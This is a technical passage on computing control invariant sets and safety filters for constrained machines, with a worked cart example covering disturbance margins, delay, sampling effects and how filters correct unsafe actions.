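Some systems need infinitely many passes. One example is the single-state system x⁺ = 2x + u with |x| ≤ 10 and |u| ≤ 1. The state doubles at every step, and the action can only pull it back by 1. The largest control invariant set is |x| ≤ 1, but the passes give |x| ≤ 5.5, then 3.25, then 2.125, halving the distance to 1 each time without ever reaching it. Stopping early is unsafe because the tenth set still contains x = 1.005, and from there the state breaks its limit by the eleventh step whatever the actions are.

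The sets in this example converge to the right answer, but Bertsekas showed that this does not always happen, using a one-dimensional system whose dynamics have a jump. For a simpler example, suppose an operator sets a timer once, to any whole number of steps, and the machine fails when the timer runs out. Before the timer is set, the machine can survive any given number of steps, so no pass of the iteration removes this starting state, even though the machine eventually fails whatever number the operator picks.

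Bertsekas proved that the iteration converges under a compactness condition. For linear systems, this condition holds if the state limits form a closed and bounded set and the permitted actions form a closed set. This is a practical reason for closing off the cart's track at p = −100. If there are finitely many states and actions, the iteration also stops after finitely many passes.

For systems such as x⁺ = 2x + u, making each pass slightly stricter often solves the problem. If each pass requires the next state to land in the current set shrunk by 10%, the bounds on |x| become 5, 2.75, 1.74, 1.28, 1.08 and 0.98. The last interval passes the ordinary test for control invariance, so the designer can stop there. It is less than 2% smaller than the largest control invariant set.

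The iteration can also run outwards from a small set that is already control invariant. Each pass then adds the states from which one permitted action leads into the current set. Every resulting set is control invariant, so the designer may stop after any pass. For the cart, the stationary states are a natural starting set. Three outward passes give a small but safe set with speeds of up to 3 m/s, and the sixth pass gives the 14-sided polytope. Three inward passes leave a set that still contains the state p = 4.5, v = 5, from which full braking stops the cart 75 cm beyond the wall.

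### Fixed controllers and maximal output admissible sets

The calculation is easier if the machine keeps its own controller and the filter may change only the target. Suppose the cart's controller steers to a target position r with

a = (r − p) − 1.75v

With a target of r = 9, the cart at p = 4, v = 4 accelerates at −2, −2, −1.5 and −1 m/s², then brakes more and more gently and settles at 9 m without breaking any limit. This combination of target and state belongs to the maximal output admissible set, which contains every combination for which the machine stays within its limits forever if the target stays constant. Gilbert and Tan developed the theory in *Linear systems with state and control constraints* (1991).

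The controller determines every action, so there are no action variables to eliminate. Each future step adds its own linear inequalities in r, p and v. There are infinitely many steps, but a stable controller brings the machine to rest, so the later inequalities usually become redundant. They may not if the machine settles exactly on a limit. The standard remedy, described in *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky, 2026), is to allow only targets whose resting point lies a small distance ε inside the limits. A finite list of inequalities is then enough.

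Fixing the controller makes the set smaller. At p = 6, v = 4, the cart can still stop at the wall by braking fully. But the controller above would command a = r − 13. The brakes can deliver this only if the target r is at least 11 m, which is beyond the wall. The state is therefore inadmissible for every target, although it belongs to the control invariant set.

A reference governor applies this set at runtime by changing the target instead of the action. One common version picks the admissible target closest to the requested one. Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky extend the method to limits that a single polytope can't express, such as the free space between buildings. They describe the space as polytopes that meet at shared faces. For two neighbours, they remove the inequality that separates them and keep the others, which yields a convex bridge across both. They compute an admissible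 set for each bridge, so the governor can move the target from one region to the next while accounting for dynamics and speed limits. If all the regions are boxes, the calculation only requires scaling and shifting a few base polytopes, which is fast enough to do during operation. The guarantees hold for linear systems that already have a stabilising controller.

### Cost in higher dimensions

The cart, with two state variables and one action, is about the easiest case. Larger systems are hard because of elimination. If 20 rows bound an action variable from above and 20 from below, eliminating it creates 400 rows. If these split evenly for the next action variable, eliminating that one creates 40,000. Most of these rows are redundant, but testing each one requires solving a linear program, and the next pass repeats the whole process. *Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017) describes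 the one-step calculation as often prohibitively complex in high dimension, even for linear systems.

Blanchini, Miani and Savorgnan point out in *Dynamic augmentation and complexity reduction of set-based constrained control* that the largest polytopic set often has a very complex description, and that the complexity of the associated controller rises drastically with it. Each side of the polytope adds an inequality that a filter must handle at every step.

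#### Fixing the shape in advance

A designer can decide beforehand how many sides the polytope may have and look for a control invariant set of that form. For the cart, one sloping row at the wall is enough. The limits p ≤ 10, p + 2.25v ≤ 11.125 and |v| ≤ 5, with matching rows at the far end, form a control invariant set with six sides instead of 14. This set is safe, but it excludes harmless states such as p = 4, v = 4, so at 4 m/s the cart has to start braking at about 2.1 m instead of 6 m.

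Gupta, Köroğlu and Falcone, in *Computation of robust control invariant sets with predefined complexity for uncertain systems*, automate this approach for systems with uncertain parameters. Ellipsoids are an older choice of fixed shape. Bertsekas showed how to use a matrix recursion to compute an invariant ellipsoid and a linear controller that keeps the state inside it. The recursion takes little computation even as the dimension grows. The method works only if some linear controller can stabilise the system and the limits on the actions are loose enough.

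#### Splitting the system into parts

Suppose the cart can move in two directions, each with its own motor, track and speed limit. The state now has four components, but the directions don't affect each other, so two lists of 14 rows, one for each direction, describe the safe set without a four-dimensional calculation.

Now suppose the motors share a combined limit, |a₁| + |a₂| ≤ 2. The directions are no longer independent, since braking at the full 2 m/s² in one leaves nothing for the other. The designer can still separate them by reserving 1 m/s² for each, but the stopping distance from 4 m/s then doubles from 4 m to 8 m. Decomposition usually adds caution of this kind, because each part has to allow for whatever the others might do. Kern (2019) reduces this caution by using families of sets instead of one fixed set per subsystem. The dynamics of these sets then describe the connected system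 with fewer variables than the full state. Subsystems that exchange information about their connections can perform better.

#### Zonotopes

A zonotope is described by a centre and a list of generators, and calculations with it require neither vertices nor elimination. In *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes*, Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano (2024) compute an inner approximation of the states from which a linear system with 100 state variables can reach a target set in 20 steps while staying within its limits. The computation takes under 15 seconds on a standard computer. The guarantee extends beyond those 20 steps to all time only if the target set is itself control invariant, as in the outward iteration.

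Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff (2024), in *Scalable Computation of Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems*, apply zonotopes to nonlinear machines. Their algorithm grows a set around a steady state:

1. A method for linear systems supplies a first zonotope.
2. The algorithm keeps the directions of the generators and treats their lengths as unknowns. A convex program looks for lengths that enlarge the zonotope while an approximate model still predicts that the state returns to it after one step. The same program finds a controller that achieves this.
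3. The algorithm repeats step 2 until the volume hardly increases.
4. A separate calculation encloses everything the true nonlinear system could do within one step, including the effect of disturbances. If this enclosure respects the limits and ends inside the zonotope, the set is proven safe. Otherwise the algorithm makes its approximate model more cautious and tries again.

The enclosure in step 4 covers the whole time interval, so the limits also hold between samples, which the cart's polytope could not guarantee. The controller simply takes the generator weights that produce the current state and applies them to a second set of generators that describes the actions.

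Schäfer and colleagues tested the method on 13 systems with two to 20 state variables. For 12 of them, it produced a verified set, each within about two minutes on a laptop. For the other, a two-link pendulum with a single motor called the pendubot, it found a candidate set but could not prove the set safe. The method does not guarantee that verification will succeed, but it never labels an unverified set as safe.

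The choice of shape affects the size of the set even in two dimensions. On one example, the zonotope had 14% more volume than an invariant ellipsoid from an earlier method. On a jet engine model, a 24-sided polytope from an earlier method was larger than the zonotope, partly because polytopes need not be symmetric and partly because that method uses nonlinear effects that a linearised model ignores. Schäfer and Althoff's *Computing Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems Using Polynomial Controller Synthesis* later replaced the linearisation with polynomials and obtained better results, especially in higher dimensions.

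### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

For nonlinear systems or limits with gaps and obstacles, the safe set may not be convex, in which case any polytope inside it leaves out some safe states. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can represent sets of any shape because it computes a number V(x) for each state x instead of a list of inequalities. V(x) is the smallest margin to the limits that the system will ever have after starting from x, if the controller acts to keep that smallest margin as large as possible. The safe set consists of the states with V(x) ≥ 0.

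If the wall is the only limit and the cart is moving towards it in continuous time, V = 10 − p − v²/4. At p = 8 and v = 4, V is −2, because the cart would stop 2 m past the wall even with the hardest braking. At p = 4 and v = 4, V is +2.

Few systems have such a formula. The usual method is to divide the state space into a grid and solve a partial differential equation for V numerically. In discrete time, the calculation closely resembles the backward iteration. If g(x) is the margin in state x, each pass replaces V(x) with the smaller of g(x) and the largest value of V that a permitted action can reach in one step. This rule does not require a linear model or a convex set. For a square pillar, g is the distance to the pillar.

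The drawback is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, six variables need 10¹² grid points, or 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per value. The table compares this growth with the computing times that Schäfer and colleagues report for a chain of masses connected by nonlinear springs and dampers, where each mass adds two state variables.

| State variables | Grid points, at 100 per variable | Zonotope method, total time |
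|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 8 s |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 43 s |
| 6 | 10¹² | 34 s |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 61 s |
| 20 | 10⁴⁰ | 124 s |

A grid approximates the largest safe set, whatever its shape, while the zonotope method returns one symmetric set around a steady state and doesn't show how much of the largest safe set is missing. The grid is often the better choice for a system with two or three state variables. For a larger system, a grid on a simplified version is useful for checking how much of the safe set a polytope leaves out.

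Other methods for nonlinear systems approximate the largest set from outside or from inside, but only an inner approximation is safe for a safety filter to use as it stands. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) replaces the dynamics with a directed graph, and each iteration gives an outer approximation, which may still contain states from which the limits cannot always be kept. Brown, Khajenejad and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems*, approximate the set from inside to within a guaranteed robustness margin.

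A filter can also work without an explicit description of the set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that the states from which a robust predictive controller can find a plan form a robust control invariant set, provided every plan ends in a known invariant set. A predictive safety filter can therefore test a state by searching for such a plan, and the designer only has to compute the small set where the plans end.

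## Adding margins for disturbance, model error and delay

The cart's 14-sided safe set works only if the cart moves exactly as its model predicts. Suppose worn brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2. At p = 6 and v = 4, the filter commands full braking, which the model predicts will stop the cart at the wall. But the cart now needs 5.33 m to stop instead of 4 m, so it hits the wall at 2 m/s. Half a second earlier, at p = 4 and v = 4, full braking would still have stopped it at 9.33 m. The filter did not intervene then because the nominal safe set allows coasting from that state.

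Delay has a similar effect. If the brakes work perfectly but the command takes effect one step late, the cart travels 2 m in the meantime and has 2 m too little room to stop. In both cases the filter must leave a margin based on a bound on how far the machine's behavior can depart from its model.

### Disturbance sets

So far, the cart's filter has been designed for w = 0 in the model x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w. A robust filter is designed for a w that can take any value in a bounded set W, called the disturbance set, and can change at every step. If the cart's true acceleration can differ from the commanded one by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction, W consists of the points w = d(0.125, 0.5) with |d| ≤ 0.5. This covers the worn brakes or a 5% downhill slope, but not both at once.

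Errors in A and B can be included in the same disturbance set. If the true matrices differ from the model's by ΔA and ΔB, the error in one step is ΔA x + ΔB u + w. The limits on x and u bound this sum, so Schoellig and colleagues describe collecting all of it in one larger disturbance set. The drawback is that the filter assumes the largest error everywhere. The worn brakes lose a quarter of the commanded braking, so gentle braking at 0.4 m/s² falls short by only 0.1 m/s², but W still allows for 0.5 m/s².

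### Shrinking the limits by W

To keep the next state inside a polytope despite the disturbance, the filter aims for a smaller polytope inside it. The smaller one contains the points that remain in the original after the addition of any w in W. Its name is the Pontryagin difference, written X ⊖ W for a polytope X. Lorenzetti and Pavone (2019), in *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme*, give the formula for computing it row by row. Each row Hᵢx ≤ hᵢ keeps its left-hand side, and its right-hand side becomes

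hᵢ − max Hᵢw, with the maximum taken over all w in W

If W is a polytope, each maximum is a linear program, and the designer can solve all of them before the machine runs. For the cart, the disturbance changes p + 2v by 1.125d, which is at most 0.56, so the limit of 14 drops to 13.44. The limit in the wall row, p ≤ 10, drops by only 0.06. The margins add no rows, so the runtime check takes no longer.

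Limits on actions also need a margin if the actuator can overshoot its command. Kamath and colleagues shrink the set of permitted commands for their spacecraft so that the true output stays within the original limits. If an acceleration above 2 m/s² would topple the cart's load, the filter would have to keep its commands within 1.5 m/s².

### Robust control invariant sets

Shrinking the nominal safe set once is not enough. The state p = 6, v = 4 is in the nominal set. Full braking takes the model from there to p = 7.75 and v = 3, where p + 1.5v is 12.25. That equals the nominal limit but exceeds the shrunk limit of 11.81, so no action passes.

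The shrinking therefore has to happen inside the backward iteration. Each pass keeps only the states from which some permitted action takes the model into the current set shrunk by W. When a pass removes nothing, the result is a robust control invariant set, in which every state has an action that keeps the system in the set whatever disturbance in W occurs. For the cart, the iteration gives these rows at the wall:

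| Row | Nominal limit | Robust limit | Margin for W at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 10 | 10 | 0.06 |
| p + 0.5v | 10.25 | 10.19 | 0.19 |
| p + v | 11 | 10.75 | 0.31 |
| p + 1.5v | 12.25 | 11.69 | 0.44 |
| p + 2v | 14 | 13 | 0.56 |
| p + 2.5v | 16.25 | 14.69 | 0.69 |
| p + 3v | redundant | 16.75 | 0.81 |
| p + 3.5v | redundant | 19.19 | 0.94 |

At 4 m/s, the cart's position limit is now 4.69 m instead of 6 m. The state p = 4, v = 4 is still within the limit, but the filter now requires a ≤ −1.45 there, whereas the nominal filter allowed the cart to coast.

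For other systems the iteration may need infinitely many passes, as it did without disturbances. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) gives two ways to approximate the largest robust set. The first approximates it from outside, as closely as the designer likes, but tolerates a small violation of the limits. The second approximates it from inside. For a fixed controller, *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) gives conditions under which finitely many passes are enough, and a bound on their number. Its results also cover systems whose matrix A varies within a known family.

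### Tubes around a planned path

A predictive filter checks a path of many steps, and the possible error grows along it. With an acceleration error of 0.5 m/s² and no correction, the cart could be 1 m from its planned position after 2 s and 4 m after 4 s. Margins of that size would leave little room for planning. In reality the machine can correct its course as it goes, and tube methods take this into account by including a simple feedback rule:

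u = ū + K(x − x̄)

Here x̄ and ū are the planned state and action, and K is a fixed matrix. The deviation e = x − x̄ follows e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w. A suitable K shrinks old deviations as new disturbances arrive, so the state stays within a bounded region around the plan, called the tube.

The table shows how far the cart's position can deviate under the feedback K = (−1, −1.75), which the fixed controller used earlier to steer the cart to a target.

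| Steps ahead | Without feedback (m) | With feedback (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.49 |
| Long run | no bound | 0.50 |

*System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) describes the two most widely used versions. In constraint tightening, the margin grows with each step of the plan. After i steps, the limits shrink by the set

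W ⊕ (A + BK)W ⊕ … ⊕ (A + BK)ⁱ⁻¹W

where ⊕ denotes the sum of two sets. The other version uses the long-run limit of these sets at every step. This limit is the minimal robust positively invariant set, the smallest set that the deviation never leaves once inside. A constant tube is simpler but more cautious in the first few steps.

The feedback also uses part of the actuator's range. The cart's constant tube extends 0.5 m in position, 0.5 m/s in speed and 0.75 m/s² in acceleration, so the plan must keep p below 9.5 m and |a| within 1.25 m/s². If the plan starts from the cart's actual state at 4 m/s, braking must begin at about 3.1 m. The robust control invariant set allowed braking to begin as late as 4.69 m, because it leaves the choice of action open at every step.

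Some designs simplify the tube or adjust it to waste less room. For a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) uses ellipsoids of a fixed shape, so a single number δᵢ describes the tube at step i. This number follows δᵢ₊₁ = 0.815δᵢ + δ₁ and levels off at about 5.4 times its initial value. *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (2022) optimises the tightening itself for systems with a polytopic W.

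### Errors in the measured state

The filter has only an estimate of the state. If the cart's position is accurate to 0.1 m and its speed to 0.2 m/s, the true value of p + 2v can be up to 0.5 higher than the estimate. The row formula handles this error the same way as a disturbance.

Over many steps, estimation errors also move the machine, because the feedback reacts to them. Lorenzetti and Pavone therefore track two errors together: the gap between the true and the estimated state, and the gap between the estimate and the plan. They compute one robust invariant set for the pair. The state limits shrink by the sum of the two errors, and the action limits shrink by K times the second. The runtime optimisation is no more complex than with perfect measurements. The method assumes bounded sensor noise, and falsified sensor data may exceed that bound.

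### Between samples

The cart's 6 cm overshoot at the wall comes from checking the limits only at the samples. Schutz, Vallon and colleagues (2025) show how this can mislead in *On Sampling Time and Invariance*, using a system with the same matrices as the cart. They computed its largest control invariant set for decisions every 0.5 s and again for decisions every 1.5 s. The second set was larger because the limits were checked less often, not because a slower controller is safer. A plan made with the 1.5 s model broke the limits when they checked it every 0.5 s.

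The cart's overshoot is at most 2 × 0.5²/8 = 0.0625 m under full braking, so moving the wall row to p ≤ 9.9375 before computing the safe set keeps the cart from passing the wall. More general rules can be far more cautious. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) shrinks the limits by the sampling interval times the fastest rate at which the state can change. With one rate for both of the cart's variables, this removes 2.5 m of track and halves the speed limit to 2.5 m/s. The rule is this cautious because it doesn't take into account that the next sample must also lie within the limits.

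A designer can also check the motion within a step directly. The cart's position is a quadratic function of time between samples, so a formula gives its peak. For linear systems without such a formula, *Rigorous constraint satisfaction for sampled linear systems* (Schulze Darup, 2016) presents an algorithm that splits the interval into pieces and bounds the slope and curvature of each row's left-hand side on every piece. The algorithm keeps splitting until its upper bound on the peak is as tight as the designer wants.

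All of this may be unnecessary at high sampling rates. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) points out that violations between samples can then be inconsequential or even undetectable. With 100 decisions per second, the cart would overshoot by 0.025 mm.

### Delay

A constant delay is the easier kind to handle. The filter stores the commands that have not yet taken effect, uses the model to predict the state in which the next command will take effect, and checks the command at that state. With a delay of one step, the filter must command full braking at p = 4 instead of p = 6 for a cart coasting at 4 m/s. Disturbances during the delay increase the required margin, here by 0.06 m in position and 0.25 m/s in velocity.

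If commands are only sometimes late, the filter has to allow for the previous action lasting longer than intended. At p = 4 and v = 4, the nominal set permits coasting, but if the next command is late, the cart will reach p = 8 still moving at 4 m/s. To keep the cart in the nominal safe set after two steps of the same action, the filter has to require a ≤ −0.875.

Schutz and colleagues develop this idea for controllers that update less often to save energy or computation. Their M-step hold control invariant sets contain the states from which the controller can respect the limits at every sample while changing its action only every M samples. Sets for larger M lie inside those for smaller M. A controller can therefore switch to faster updates anywhere in its current set, but it must bring the state into the smaller set before switching to slower ones. In the robust version, W grows with the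 time since the last measurement.

### Where the bound comes from

Everything above takes W as given, but a guarantee computed with too small a W does not hold. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) state in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that hard guarantees require a model that covers all safety-relevant behavior of the real system. They recommend probabilistic methods when the errors cannot be bounded by sets.

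#### Physics

A designer can sometimes derive the error bound. Schutz and colleagues replace the dynamics sin(x) + u with the linear x + u, for |x| ≤ 1. In that range, x and sin(x) differ by at most 1/6, and integrating this difference bounds the error after t seconds by (eᵗ − 1)/6. That is 0.018 after 0.1 s and 0.29 after 1 s. The bound holds for every permitted state and action, so the resulting guarantee covers the worst case, but not effects that the designer left out, such as ice on the cart's track.

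#### Recorded data

The alternative is to measure the model's error. For each recorded step, the designer computes the residual x⁺ − Ax − Bu, which is the value of w that would explain the data. A cart with worn brakes that receives the command −2 loses 0.75 m/s in one step instead of 1, so the residual in speed is 0.25 m/s. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) identifies disturbance sets this way for a cart pole, a chemical reactor and a quadrotor. In the quadrotor test, the extra lift near the ground appeared almost entirely in the residual in vertical speed, as expected from physics.

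Conformance checking tests whether the model with its disturbance set accounts for the recorded behaviour. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) defines a model as reachset conformant if every measured output lies in the set of outputs that the model can reach at that time. The paper contrasts this with an older technique that assumes the error bounds and looks for model parameters consistent with all the data. On real robot arms, the older technique often found no such parameters, so its users had to raise the bounds by hand. They also excluded outliers, which is risky for a safety filter because W has to cover those rare large errors.

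A set W that passes the test on recorded data may still miss future behaviour. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, calculate how much confidence the data justify. Their method fixes the directions of the uncertainty sets' generators and uses a linear program to find small generator lengths for which the model still covers every recorded trace. For a pendulum with five generator lengths, 500 traces are enough to conclude, with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶, that the model covers a new trace with probability at least 95%. Raising this bound to 98% takes about 1,160 traces. With 200 traces from an industrial robot, the guaranteed coverage was 97% on average, and the identified model achieved about 98%.

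A pendulum trace lasts half a second, so 95% coverage allows one half-second trace in twenty to fall outside the model. The filter's proof does not apply to such a trace, though it need not end in a crash. The coverage figures also assume that new traces come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, and a heavier load or a colder day can break that assumption.

#### Learned error models

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that learns an unknown function from data and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. In control, it can learn the difference between the simple model's predictions and the machine's actual behavior. The uncertainty is small near the data and usually grows farther away, so the margin can vary with the state instead of being set for the worst case everywhere.

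Designers often use a chance constraint, which requires a limit to hold with at least a chosen probability. If the predicted position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the wall row needs a margin of 0.16 m for 95% and 0.31 m for 99.9%. Even at 99.9% per step, a cart that makes 7,200 decisions an hour and plans right up to the tightened limit each time would cross the true limit about seven times an hour. A joint chance constraint avoids part of this problem by bounding the probability of any violation along the planned path.

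Schoellig and colleagues point out that these models predict only one step, so longer predictions need approximations, some of which ignore correlations between steps. They also show the effect of wrong prior assumptions, using the example of a car that learns the height of unknown terrain but has no measurements along one stretch. The uncertainty covers the true profile across this gap when the assumptions are suitable, but otherwise the prediction is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is too small to reveal the error. A designer can use the model's confidence region as W to compute a robust set, but the guarantee remains probabilistic because the region may not contain the true value.

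### Margin against usable room

Larger disturbance sets cost more than proportionally. This table repeats the cart's robust set for several bounds on the acceleration error:

| Acceleration error, up to (m/s²) | Braking the cart can count on (m/s²) | Furthest safe position at 4 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −6.00 |
| 2 | 0 | none |

In the last row the robust set is empty, and even a stationary cart is unsafe, because the disturbance could set it moving and then cancel every attempt to brake. Limits that are too tight can also make the set empty. The cart's tube is 1 m wide in position, so with that feedback rule no plan fits on a track shorter than 1 m. More generally, the minimal robust invariant set lies inside every other robust invariant set for the same controller, so if it does not fit within the limits, none of the others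 do.

If the set is empty, the designer has no guarantee and has to change something, although the machine may still be safe because W may be too cautious. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) shrinks the limits for motion between samples and then again for the tube. If the result has no interior, the remedy is a smaller error bound or a shorter sampling interval. The designer may reduce the error bound only if better data or a better model justifies it. Otherwise, the designer can fit stronger brakes or choose a K that holds the machine closer to its plan.

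The calculation can also run in reverse. *Computation of Input Disturbance Sets for Constrained Output Reachability* (Mulagaleti, Bemporad and Zanon, 2021) starts from the outputs a system may produce and computes a disturbance set that matches them. For example, an operator who needs the cart to travel at 4 m/s as far as p = 2 can read from the table that the acceleration error must stay below 1 m/s², then specify the brakes and their maintenance to meet that limit.

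## Deciding what happens to an action outside the limits

Once the designer has a safe set, the filter can work out which actions are safe in the current state, but it still needs a rule for proposals that are not. Take the cart at p = 4 and v = 4, with the nominal 14-sided set and no disturbance. If it accelerates at a, the model puts it at p⁺ = 6 + 0.125a and v⁺ = 4 + 0.5a. Each row at the wall then gives an upper bound on a:

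| Row on the next state | Bound on a |
|---|---|
| p ≤ 10 | 32 |
| p + 0.5v ≤ 10.25 | 6 |
| p + v ≤ 11 | 1.6 |
| p + 1.5v ≤ 12.25 | 0.29 |
| p + 2v ≤ 14 | 0 |
| p + 2.5v ≤ 16.25 | 0.18 |

The strictest row, p + 2v ≤ 14, gives the limit a ≤ 0 found earlier, and the brakes set the lower bound, so the safe actions run from −2 to 0. Suppose the controller proposes +2. The common methods send quite different commands to the motor:

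| Response | Acceleration sent (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Replacement by a braking fallback | −2 |
| Projection | 0 |
| Radial scaling | 0 |
| Reference governor, stopping 0.1 m short of the wall | −1.1 |
| Barrier condition, slack may halve at each step | −1 |
| Predictive safety filter with a five-step plan | 0 |

All six commands are safe, but they differ in how much of the proposed action they keep, how early the filter intervenes, and how much the designer has to compute beforehand.

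### Replacement by a fallback

The simplest filter accepts or rejects. Krasowski and colleagues write the rule with a check φ(x, u), which equals 1 if the filter can verify the action u in state x, and a replacement function ψ(x), which ignores the proposal:

action sent = u if φ(x, u) = 1, and ψ(x) otherwise

The replacement can be a failsafe controller, such as full braking, or a random draw from the safe actions, which for the cart are those between −2 and 0. A random draw requires the whole safe action set. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a failsafe controller is the only feasible option if computing that set takes too long.

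The machine stays safe if it starts in a state with at least one verified action, the check accepts only actions that lead to another such state, and the fallback ψ always returns a verified action. Full braking meets the last condition for the cart at p = 4 because it stops the cart at 8 m. The fallback then has to release the brakes, because holding a = −2 would send the cart backwards.

This method is simple because it only checks whether a single action is safe, without any optimisation, and engineers can test the fallback separately. But the fallback doesn't depend on the rejected proposal, so +0.1, which barely exceeds the limit, triggers the same full braking as +2. If the controller keeps proposing +2, the cart brakes fully for three steps and reaches 7.75 m at 1 m/s. At that point +2 is safe again, so the passengers feel full acceleration immediately after full braking.

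### Projection

Projection sends the safe action closest to the proposal u₀:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to HBu ≤ h − HAx and the limits on actions

This is a quadratic program, and for the cart its solution is 0. When only one row aᵀu ≤ b is violated and the corrected action satisfies the rest, there is a formula. The filter subtracts a multiple of a that is just large enough to reach the boundary:

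u = u₀ − a(aᵀu₀ − b)/(aᵀa)

The two motors share a 3 kW battery, so the proposal (2, 2) exceeds the limit by 1 kW. Projection reduces each motor's power by 0.5 kW, giving (1.5, 1.5).

Which allowed action is closest depends on how the designer measures distance. If changes to motor 1 count nine times as much in the squared distance, the closest allowed action is (1.9, 1.1). When actions have different units, such as a steering angle and a braking force, no choice of weights is neutral. If a car should brake rather than swerve, the designer needs to put a large weight on changes to steering.

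Projection keeps the machine safe forever if H and h describe a control invariant set. If they described only the original limits on position and speed, projection would leave the action +2 unchanged, and the cart could no longer stop before the wall.

Of all the methods, projection makes the smallest change to each action and leaves safe actions unchanged, but it acts late. If the controller keeps proposing +2, the cart coasts for half a second and then brakes as hard as it can for two seconds. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* lists this abruptness as a typical weakness of filters that only check whether the next state is in the set.

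Commercial projection software needs careful configuration. For example, users can set MathWorks' projection block to ignore both the constraints and the action bounds when the problem has no solution. The block then outputs the unmodified action, according to the company's page *Constraint Enforcement*.

### Radial scaling

Radial scaling shrinks the full range of actions until it fits inside the safe set. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, call it the ray mask. It works in four steps:

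1. Find the centre c of the safe action set.
2. Draw a ray from c through the proposal u₀.
3. Measure the distance along the ray from c to the edge of the safe set, λₛ, and to the edge of the full action range, λ.
4. Send u = c + (λₛ/λ)(u₀ − c).

For the cart, c is −1. In the upward direction, λₛ is 1 and λ is 3, so the method divides every distance above −1 by three. The proposed action +2 becomes 0. But −0.5, which was already safe, becomes −1 + 0.5/3 ≈ −0.83, so the cart brakes harder than it needs to.

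The method needs a convex safe action set whose centre and boundary the filter can compute. As with projection, the system stays safe over time only if the safe actions come from a control invariant set.

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare scaling with projection and propose a gentler version. They replace the factor u₀ − c by a hyperbolic tangent of the distance, which leaves safe actions closer to where they were and moves unsafe ones close to the boundary. Applying the formulas to the cart gives:

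| Proposal | Replacement by full braking | Projection | Linear scaling | Hyperbolic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.83 | −0.54 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.61 |

The hyperbolic version is not always gentler than linear scaling. It changes an action of −1.5, which linear scaling leaves unchanged because the safe set and the full range end at the same point in that direction.

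Scaling keeps different proposed actions different, while projection can map them to the same action, as when it sends both +1 and +2 to 0. This matters mostly when a learning agent has to tell its actions apart. Scaling is not clearly faster than projection. Walter and colleagues note that when the safe action set is given directly, scaling takes one linear program and projection takes one quadratic program. When the filter has to derive the set from limits on the state, scaling also requires finding the set's centre, which takes a further quadratic or conic program.

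### Reference governors

A reference governor changes the target and leaves the controller alone. The cart's fixed controller from earlier, a = (r − p) − 1.75v, gives +2 at p = 4 and v = 4 if the operator has asked for r = 13, a point 3 m behind the wall. The version that Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky describe as a command governor solves

minimise ‖s − r‖² subject to (s, x) being in the maximal output admissible set

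where s is the target it passes on. With a safety distance of ε = 0.1 m, the admissible target closest to 13 is 9.9. The controller then outputs 9.9 − 11 = −1.1 without any correction to the action itself.

If some target is admissible at the start, the system stays safe at every later step, because the governor can always keep the previous target. Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky also recall that if the operator's target is constant and lies at least ε inside the limits, the governor passes it on unchanged after finitely many steps.

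Filtering the goal leaves the controller and its feedback as designed, so the proof that the controller is stable still applies, as *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) explains. The other methods can't easily preserve this proof, because a filter that overrides actions changes the feedback law the proof covers.

A governor only works if the machine has a stabilising controller with a target to adjust. It suits a neural network that chooses waypoints for an autopilot, but not one that outputs motor torques directly. It also covers fewer states than a projection filter, as in the earlier example with p = 6, v = 4.

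### Barrier conditions

A control barrier function makes the filter act before the boundary. For a row Hᵢx ≤ hᵢ, define the slack as hᵢ − Hᵢx, the room left before the state reaches the limit. (This is unrelated to the slack variable of a soft constraint.) The barrier condition lets the slack shrink by at most a fraction γ in one step:

hᵢ − Hᵢx⁺ ≥ (1 − γ)(hᵢ − Hᵢx), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

Substituting the linear model turns this into a linear inequality in u for every row:

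HᵢBu ≤ hᵢ − HᵢAx − (1 − γ)(hᵢ − Hᵢx)

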